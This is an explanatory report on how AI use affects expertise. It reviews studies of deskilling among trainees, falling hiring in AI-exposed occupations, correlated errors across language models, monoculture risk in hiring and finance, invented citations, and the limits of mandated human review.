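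Reallocation could well happen, but the letter goes too far in claiming that Budzyń and colleagues showed it. Their study found no improvement in the doctors on any measure. To show reallocation, a study would have to find that people got better at something else while getting worse at the task they had handed over.

It also matters whether a firm chooses to give up a skill. A firm can decide that its accountants no longer need to know how depreciation works and make someone else responsible for the tax reports. The accounting firm lost the skill without deciding to. Its accountants remained legally responsible for reports they didn't understand, and neither they nor their managers knew the skill was gone until they needed it.

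## Do beginners who learn with AI become able to check it?

A trainee who joins a firm after AI has taken over the drafting may never learn to draft. This never-skilling may do more harm in the long run than deskilling, because an expert who is out of practice can practise, while someone who never learned has to start from the beginning, perhaps in mid-career.

Professions have mostly taught judgment as a by-product of routine work. A junior lawyer writing a memo on ending a supply contract reads thirty cases and cites nine, and a partner crosses out the one that a higher court has overturned. A junior analyst builds a valuation, and a senior colleague asks why the profit margin doubles in the third year. Each junior will probably recognise that kind of mistake next time.

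Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, argue that people acquire an ability by attempting, failing and revising, and that looking at finished products is no substitute, just as nobody learns to paint by examining finished paintings. This is slightly overstated, since law students learn a good deal from reading finished judgments. But judgments and memos from language models both leave out most of the arguments that were tried and dropped along the way.

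### Programmers learning a new tool

The most direct test comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other parts of the program run. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

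The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where the researchers did the work. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm.

People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But AI did help some people finish in time, since everyone with it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

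The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code and were the part of the quiz closest to checking an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI did better because they had made more mistakes of their own. That group ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and had to find out what was wrong before going on. Many of their errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works.

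More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls the group mostly junior. They were beginners only at Trio. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience, though the least experienced group had only four people. A long career may therefore not protect someone learning something new.

### Asking for code and asking for explanations

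Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked with the assistant.

| What they used the assistant for | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| A few questions at first, then all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly fixing or checking their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
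| Conceptual questions only | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Writing the code, then answering questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI, while the twelve in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The four who kept asking the assistant whether their code was right or what was wrong with it scored lowest and worked slowest. A junior lawyer who asks a model to confirm its own citations gets an unreliable answer and may also be learning as little as these four did.

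These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant. People who ask conceptual questions may be more curious or better programmers to begin with, in which case telling others to ask such questions would achieve less than the table suggests. However, people who typed out the assistant's code by hand spent longer on it but scored no better than those who pasted it in, which points to thinking as the important factor.

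The session took about an hour, and the quiz came straight afterwards. Participants received $150 regardless of how they performed and were told to work as fast as possible, so they had little reason to learn Trio properly. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of late 2026. Today's coding agents can write a whole program with hardly any conversation, and Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to leave people knowing even less. The study also had no group that got help from a human colleague, who might have handed over the answer too.

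### Giving up sooner

People may also try less hard after using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some had a chatbot while they worked on practice problems. The researchers had given it the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". Then the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems, which they could skip without penalty.

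| Final three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could have met that threshold by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they used a short test before the practice instead, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence for the claim about persistence therefore comes mainly from the reading experiment, which was the smallest.

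In the second experiment, 61% of the people with the chatbot said they had mostly used it to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the chatbot. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were worse at fractions, but they could have been less interested.

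The reading result must mostly reflect effort, since people are unlikely to have lost the ability to read in a quarter of an hour. The Polish doctors' fall in detection may also have reflected effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that unaided work feels slower once people are used to instant answers. Annoyance at losing the chatbot could also explain the result, and participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day. Even a short-lived effect might add up for a trainee, though, because someone who gives up early every day gets less practice.

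### Consultants who could do the work but not explain it

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a larger trial that used professionals and harder tasks. In early 2024, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 1,000 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with GPT-4 or with ordinary web resources, and 487 finished. Each did two of three 90-minute data science tasks: cleaning data with code, answering statistical questions, and building a predictive model. More than 60% had never coded or knew only the basics. The researchers had designed the tasks so that GPT-4 got them wrong on its own.

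On the coding task, the consultants with GPT-4 fell 14 percentage points short of the firm's own data scientists in the share of correct steps they took, while those without it fell 63 points short. The consultants with GPT-4 also outscored those without it by 20 points on the statistics task and about 18 on the prediction task.

Afterwards, everyone answered five technical questions without AI, and the GPT-4 group did about as well as the others. As far as five questions can show, the consultants learned no less by using AI, though people sometimes cite this trial as evidence that AI stops people from learning. The trial does show that good work is no longer evidence of knowledge, and a manager who saw only the code might well have chosen someone from the GPT-4 group to check other people's code.

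The consultants who had used GPT-4 also became worse at predicting what it could do. For four problems that it couldn't solve, they rated its chance of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the other group did.

One result, however, suggests that beginners may catch more errors with a model than alone. Consultants with GPT-4 did better overall than those without it on the statistics task, which included finding faults in analysis plans of the kind an AI might produce. But the consultants with GPT-4 still scored 12 points below the data scientists, who had worked without AI.

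### When AI teaches well

AI can also teach very well. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from an AI tutor than from a well-designed class. They had instructed the tutor to go one step at a time and given it correct worked solutions to draw on.

Both of those choices seem to matter. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Students who used the ordinary chatbot did worse when they later solved problems without it. A version designed to guide students instead of answering for them reduced the harm. The researchers, not the students, decided who got which version, so the trial is better evidence that the design itself makes a difference than the programmers' usage patterns are.

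Supplying correct solutions matters because a beginner cannot tell when the tutor is wrong. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call it "mis-skilling" when someone learns something false and it looks like real learning. They cite an experiment in which medical students given misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students given no explanation, and their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right.

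A tutor can hold back the answer because only the student has a use for it, but people in an office need the finished memo. A trainee who asks a model for hints will look slow next to a colleague who asks it for the finished draft, even if the trainee is the one who will be able to review drafts in five years. Good results from tutoring are therefore a reason to expect that firms could train juniors well with AI, but a poor guide to what juniors will learn from the tools they already have.

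### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Beginners can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. The drafts juniors write have traditionally helped pay for their training. If AI writes those drafts more cheaply, a firm has less reason to employ juniors, and it can hope to hire experienced people trained by other firms.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used the payroll records of several million American workers to compare employment across occupations. They divided the occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups with the most such tasks and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in those two groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (1 − 89 ÷ 110). A year earlier the shortfall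 was 15%. There was no comparable gap among older workers.

Employers didn't achieve this by firing people. Young workers left or lost exposed jobs less often than before, but firms hired fewer new ones.

The timing fits AI, but the evidence that AI caused the whole gap is much weaker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, and found that young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved that gap to 9 points. In a second sample of firms, the same adjustment cut the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance. Demand for graduates may have fallen for other reasons. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

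Exposed and unexposed jobs had also diverged during the pandemic, long before ChatGPT, but had roughly returned to their earlier relative positions by late 2022. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data, which come disproportionately from large firms. Rising interest rates are a less convincing explanation, because the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked.

Young people's employment fell in occupations where users of Anthropic's Claude mostly hand whole tasks over to it, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly work through tasks with it. This is the best evidence that AI plays some part in the decline, since interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

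*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no unusual rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, whether compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now manages a restaurant still counts as employed. But that job doesn't add to the number of people who can check a valuation.

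### Trainee lawyers, analysts and researchers

None of this evidence is specifically about research, law or finance. The payroll study's examples include software developers and customer service staff. Its 22-to-25 age band misses most American lawyers, who rarely qualify before 25, and most researchers with doctorates, who start later still. Among workers aged 26 to 30, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was only about 5 points and could be due to chance. Junior analysts are more likely to be in the affected group because they often start straight after college.

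No trial seems to have followed trainees in these fields for long enough to see whether they learn to check AI output. The law students who wrote better memos with AI in Schwarcz's trial didn't take a test without it afterwards. Nearly all students working at law firms over the summer now use AI, so it will be hard to find a comparison group.

At least some observations are available from medicine. Tsim and colleagues cite a survey in which 85.5% of medical trainees used AI tools and 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI. They also mention a second-year trainee hospital doctor who struggled to explain the reasoning in an AI-generated note that was flawless in structure and detail. One anecdote proves little, but asking trainees to explain their work is easy, and a law firm or a bank could start doing it immediately.

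### How a shortage of experts builds up

If fewer people learn to check, the effect on a profession will be slow. Suppose a profession has 100 experts, 4% of them leave each year, and four juniors qualify to replace them. Then firms cut back, and only two qualify. After t years the number of experts is

50 + 50 × 0.96ᵗ.

That gives 98 experts after one year and 83 after ten. The number gradually approaches 50, at which point 4% of the experts is two people a year. If the number who qualify fell by only 19%, matching the shortfall in the payroll data, there would be about 94 experts after ten years and eventually 81.

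Training makes the delay longer. If juniors take six years to qualify, hiring fewer of them today doesn't reduce the number of experts for six years, and after ten years there are still 92. If firms then notice the problem and go back to hiring four juniors a year, the smaller groups already in training will keep qualifying for another six years, by which time 83 experts remain. Ten years after that, there are only 89.

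A profession can shrink without getting worse. If AI lets each expert do 20% more, 83 can do the work of 100. Firms could also persuade people to retire later, or train juniors faster with good tutoring. But AI also produces more work to check, and if models keep improving this quickly, nobody can say how many experts a profession will need in 2042, so firms have to guess how many trainees to hire this year.

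The same arithmetic applies even if firms don't cut hiring. Suppose four juniors still qualify each year, but two of them have learned with AI in a way that leaves them unable to check it. After ten years the profession would still have 100 qualified members, so employment figures would not change, but only 83 of those members could do the checking.

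## What happens when many decisions rest on the same AI outputs?

Even a profession with fewer skilled checkers can catch a lot of errors if its members make different mistakes. One analyst misreads a lease, another assumes too much growth, and a client who compares their reports sees that something is wrong. If both analysts relied on the same AI output, they may make the same mistake, and the client will take their agreement as evidence that they are right.

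Errors are correlated when several people or systems make them on the same cases and in the same direction. AI can cause this through a monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same model or very similar ones. Their errors can then be correlated even if they don't talk to each other or know that they share a tool.

### When averaging stops helping

Suppose fifty analysts forecast a company's earnings per share, and each typically misses by 20 cents. If their errors are independent, the overestimates and underestimates largely cancel out, and the average forecast typically misses by only about 2.8 cents (20 ÷ √50).

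Correlated errors cancel less. Statisticians write the correlation between two judges' errors as ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. The variance of N errors added together has N terms for the judges themselves and N(N − 1) terms for the pairs, each ρ times as large. The average of N equally accurate judges is therefore only as good as the average of

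N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| ρ | Three judges count as | Fifty judges count as | Typical miss of the fifty analysts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 50 | 2.8 cents |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 9.3 cents |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 17.6 cents |

The effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, so at ρ = 0.2 even a thousand analysts count as fewer than five.

A tool can therefore improve every forecast but barely improve the consensus. Suppose the fifty analysts start with ρ = 0.2, then all adopt an AI tool that halves each analyst's typical error to 10 cents but raises ρ to 0.77. The typical error of their average falls only from 9.3 cents to 8.8. The tool helps a client who reads one report much more than an investor who uses the average. If the analysts' errors had been independent before they adopted the tool, the average's typical error would have roughly tripled.

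The formula also assumes that each judge's errors average out to zero over many cases. If the tool's forecasts are always 5 cents too high, the consensus will be too, no matter how many analysts use it.

### How alike are the models' errors?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, so the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points.

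The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models' flaws have in common, because luck affects every forecaster at once. Suppose two people who have never met both put the chance of heads at about 50%. However the coin lands, both will be off by about 50 points in the same direction, so their errors are almost perfectly correlated even though neither made a mistake.

Unforeseeable luck accounts for at most about half of the models' squared error, because the Metaculus crowd had a mean squared error of 0.084 on the same questions, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. The rest could be shared misjudgment or shared ignorance of the news. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the true gap may be smaller.

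Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

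People would probably show some of this agreement too, because test writers choose tempting wrong options. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will also agree on the correct answer that it marks as wrong, which could partly explain why better models agree more.

These models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one, so the 15 models were equivalent to only 2.0 and 2.4 independent judges, respectively.

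In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) got a similar result with nine somewhat older models, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. They all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. With nine independent judges, the figure would have been about 0.02%. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the "errors" are debatable. Kohli also estimates that panels of people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. But those panels were simulations that drew ten answers at random for each question, so they could not capture any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

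Using models from different companies makes them slightly less likely to share errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the internal activity of 15 downloadable models. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

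It helps more to choose models known to differ. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts, while Grok 4's were more distinctive. Leaving Grok 4 out of the best team lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The sample was small, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

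Models can all fail together even when the correlation between each pair's errors is low. Suppose three models are each wrong on 200 of 400 questions, and each pair is wrong together on 100, as we would expect if their errors were independent. All three could still be wrong together on 100 questions, or on none. Chen found that 67 models, from GPT-5.5 to small free ones, all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, whereas a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.

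This is based on only 17 problems from a set that is now easy for leading models, so a faulty answer key or grading program may explain some of them.

### Better for each firm, worse for both

When firms compete for the same thing, sharing a more accurate tool can leave all of them worse off. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm uses either its own staff's ranking of the candidates or an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

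Suppose two candidates are equally strong and a third is weak. Each firm's staff rank the weak candidate first 20% of the time, second 30% and last 50%. The algorithm is more accurate because it ranks the weak candidate first only 10% of the time, second 40% and last 50%. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring a strong candidate.

| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
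| Firm uses its own staff | 76% | 74% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 83% | 75% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Yet when both use it, each has a 75% chance of hiring a strong candidate, compared with 76% when both rely on their own staff. The loss falls on the firm that chooses second. It has to take the second name on the algorithm's list, which is the weak candidate 40% of the time. If both firms had used their own staff, the second firm would often have had a different favourite from the first firm's, and would have hired the weak candidate only 28% of the time.

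Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always some algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately than employers' staff but leads to worse hires overall when employers share it, however good the staff are. Only some standard models of ranking meet these conditions. The harm disappears if the algorithm is much better than the staff, and it is often small. In one of their examples, the people hired are worth about 4% less in total. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

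The argument also depends on scarcity. It has little bearing on legal research, because two lawyers can cite the same correct case without using it up. It is much more relevant to investment funds looking for underpriced shares, or laboratories looking for neglected questions. If they all ask similar models where to look, they will tend to overlook the same opportunities.

A related worry is that the same people will be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank real résumés for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% with random rankings. This shows that the models tend to agree but doesn't show that they are unfair, because 20 perfect recruiters would all have interviewed the same quarter and rejected the other 75%.

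### Have the models' errors reached people?

In lab studies such as Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, many people clearly make the same error when a chatbot gives them all the same wrong answer. The evidence that this happens among real forecasters and professionals is much weaker.

Spiro studied 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast on each question before that month with its first forecast from February 2023 onwards, to see whether the crowd had moved towards the three models' forecasts. It had moved towards both the models' forecasts and the actual outcomes. After allowing for the movement towards the outcomes, Spiro estimated that the crowd had closed 2.3% of the gap between its forecasts and the models', though the data are compatible with anything from −2.7% to 7.3%.

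This null result is very weak evidence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their crowd forecast was more accurate than any of the three models. A bigger problem is that ChatGPT was about two months old at the second measurement and none of the three models existed yet, so no forecaster could have copied them.

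Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT, people had overestimated events in much the same subjects as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. That is too few subjects to establish much, but if models learned common human misconceptions from their training text, asking a model would be a poor way to find out whether a popular belief is wrong.

Li and Yu found that analysts favoured companies with good environmental, social and governance (ESG) records more after starting to use language models, which comes closest to evidence from a profession. The companies these analysts recommended buying had an average ESG score of 4.17 on one rating firm's scale before AI text first appeared in their reports, and 4.52 afterwards.

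The evidence is thinner than the large number of reports suggests. Detection software found AI text in 105 of the 32,516 reports in the final sample, written by 59 of 811 analysts. Li and Yu chose this software partly because it works well even when set to wrongly flag at most 0.5% of human-written text. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 160 reports in a sample this size, more than the 105 it flagged in total. Its true error rate may be much lower, but some of the 59 analysts may never have used AI. The software might also mistake formulaic passages about ESG for AI text, which could help explain why 70% of the flagged reports discussed ESG, compared with 36% of the rest. Many analysts in the comparison group may also have used AI without leaving any trace in their text.

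The models' preference for ESG also seems to be weakening. When fund managers ranked six drivers of a company's value from most to least important, environmental and social performance had an average rank of 5.0. GPT-3.5 ranked it higher than the managers did, at 4.1, while GPT-5 ranked it slightly lower, at 5.2. If analysts do absorb opinions from these tools, a new release could shift many of their recommendations at once without any news about the companies.

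### How one bad assessment could spread

Shared errors are most dangerous in finance, because one firm's sales change the value of what other firms own. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, examine this for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. They list the features of AI that could make a crisis more likely or worse, including similar models, few providers, excessive trust and speed. (Their executive summary began as an AI draft, which they say they edited extensively.)

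Suppose forty funds use AI tools built on similar models to assess the bonds of companies that own offices. The models were trained on data from years when rents were rising, so they understate the risk that rents will fall, and all forty funds buy the bonds. The funds now have a common exposure, meaning that a fall in rents would cause losses for all of them. The tools do well while rents keep rising, so the managers come to trust them, borrow more and check less.

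When rents fall, the tools all process the news within minutes, and the forty funds each try to sell £10 million of bonds on the same day. If buyers normally take £20 million a day, the funds are trying to sell twenty days' worth at once, and the price collapses. Funds that borrowed have to sell other assets to repay their lenders, which spreads the losses to investors who never used the tools. If the funds had used different methods and reached the same conclusion one at a time over forty days, they could have sold at close to the normal price.

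Because there are few AI providers, a faulty update or an outage at one of them could also affect most of the forty funds at once, and they might have nothing to switch to.

Researchers have observed only parts of this chain. Tests show that models make similar errors, and the drop in share trading during ChatGPT outages shows that many investors depend on one provider. The FactSet study suggests that a popular tool can make many analysts' forecasts less accurate at once, but not that their errors all run in the same direction. The simultaneous selling and the spread of losses are inferences from earlier crises. Nobody seems to have traced a fall in prices to the use of similar language models, and Cecchetti and colleagues want further research on how much the financial sector uses AI.

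### Credit ratings before 2008

Finance has already had a crisis in which many investors relied on the same faulty assessments. Before 2008, banks, insurers and pension funds around the world bought securities backed by American mortgages. Most relied on ratings from the same three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, and did not examine the underlying mortgages. Regulators encouraged this by tying many of their rules on what institutions could hold, and how much capital they needed, to the ratings.

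A security's rating depended heavily on how likely the mortgages behind it were to default together. Suppose 100 mortgages each have a 5% chance of default, and investors in the safest layer of the security lose money only if more than 15 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of such a loss is about one in 27,000. Now suppose house prices fall in one year out of ten, and each mortgage has a 23% chance of default in such a year and a 3% chance in any other. The average chance of default is still 5%, but the safest layer now loses money in almost one year out of ten.

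The rating agencies' models allowed for some correlation, but far too little for a nationwide fall in house prices. Investors would have gained little by asking each other for a second opinion, since most had read the same ratings. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who compared the "converging methods of credit assessment" of that period to a crop that a single pest can destroy.

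The comparison with AI is imperfect. The banks that created the securities paid for the ratings, so the agencies had a reason to rate them generously, and heavy borrowing caused much of the damage. Companies that sell language models don't have that particular conflict of interest. But ratings were public, and a supervisor could see which ones a bank relied on. It is much harder to find out which model a fund's analysts consulted.

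### Do AI traders follow each other?

In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). Later that year, a Federal Reserve study found some evidence against his warning about herding.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic herding experiments with AI agents in place of people. In these experiments, traders typically act in turn. Each has a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. Herding means ignoring the hint and following the others. The AI agents relied mostly on their own information and herded less than people had, so Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

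The agents did herd in some versions of the experiment. Hansen and Lee could induce herding by explicitly guiding the agents to maximise profit, as a real fund presumably would. Following other traders can be sensible, since their trades reveal some of what they know.

A larger limitation of experiments with private hints is that they can't show how often traders in a real market would end up on the same side without herding. Two agents that ignore each other will still make the same trade if they run on similar models and read the same news, but these experiments give traders different information by design.

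Other simulations have produced conflicting results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI traders kept prices close to the asset's value, whereas people usually create bubbles, but the AI traders held more similar portfolios than people do. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) found that AI agents expected recent price movements to continue, as people often do, and that changing the agents' instructions made bubbles much larger or smaller. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of this research, mentions a study in which models copied analysts' ratings when the prompt included them. That setup is closer to how analysts and investors use AI than the herding experiment is, since they often give a model other people's opinions to read.

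AI agents have already begun real trading. In May 2026, the American brokerage Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own agents to their accounts (*Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, 2026). Economists have long had ways to measure whether investors trade in the same direction, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied them to AI agents in live markets. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) has started to collect the kind of data such a study would need by recording what agents built on four model families saw before each trade.

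### False sources that seem to confirm each other

Shared errors can also get into the sources people use for checking. Suppose a model invents a paper and a researcher cites it. Google Scholar sometimes lists works that appear only in other papers' references, so a search for the title may now return an entry. A second researcher sees the entry and cites the paper too. A third asks a chatbot with a search tool whether the paper exists, and the chatbot finds two genuine articles that cite it.

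The second and third researchers checked only against material that depended on the model that invented the paper. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source is four times as likely to repeat it if it is true. Three independent sources raise the odds to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), or about 98%. If two of the sources copied the third, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. The reader usually can't tell whether the sources are independent, because the reference list looks the same either way.

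Parts of this process have already happened. Legal databases briefly carried the invented *Varghese* case, and sixteen papers apparently copied a wrong title from a conference website. Most of the false references that Zhao and colleagues tracked from preprints to journals remained in the published versions, where other researchers can copy them. Their audit may have missed some false references that had already spread, because they took a Google Scholar match as a sign that a work was real.

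False claims are harder to trace than false references, because later authors restate the claims in their own words. Other sources may repeat an invented claim and so appear to confirm it, and a new model may repeat an error because its training text included an older model's output. Both seem likely to happen, but nobody seems to have measured how often.

An invented paper can get a database entry and a list of citations, but it usually has no text, so a reader who tries to open it will normally discover that it doesn't exist. This check can fail, as it did in *Mata*, where ChatGPT had also written the copies that the lawyers filed.

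## What helps people catch AI errors?

Firms and governments often respond to worries about AI errors by promising human review, but the review may be worthless if the reviewer lacks time, skill, independent information or the authority to reject the work. A risk manager with 200 approvals a day doesn't have time to check them, and the accountants who trusted their tax program had lost the skill to check its work. The lawyers in *Mata* had no independent information because they relied on ChatGPT's own copies of the cases it cited. A junior who has to forward whatever the firm's new tool produces has no authority to reject it.

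### Rules that require a human reviewer

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can comply by having someone click "approve". Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely.

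Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule defendants' risk scores, but this typically makes their decisions worse. Green also objects that a promise of human review makes a bad system look safe and gives its owners someone else to blame. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Green would require agencies to show that their planned oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

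Much of this evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a reviewer can't look up. A lawyer can open a judgment cited in a memo and read it, so human review is more promising for citations than Green's evidence suggests. The same probably isn't true of a growth forecast in a valuation, which is also a prediction.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The high-risk list includes credit scoring and tools that help judges research the law, but most AI drafting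 in private offices falls outside it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Context includes workload, such as how many memos a partner must review before a deadline, which suppliers don't control.

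### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. The best-known test is older than ChatGPT and used a simulated AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking to request it.

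When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. But people with no AI got 49% right on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ measurably, so the study doesn't show that deciding before seeing the suggestion works better than waiting for it.

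Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference (57% right, compared with 56%). The published averages imply that it raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. If those effects held for an AI that is wrong only 1% of the time, forcing would be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least about 26 times as much harm as a rejected good suggestion (0.99 × 5 ÷ (0.01 × 19)). An error could easily be that harmful in a court filing, but that seems unlikely in a note on what to read next.

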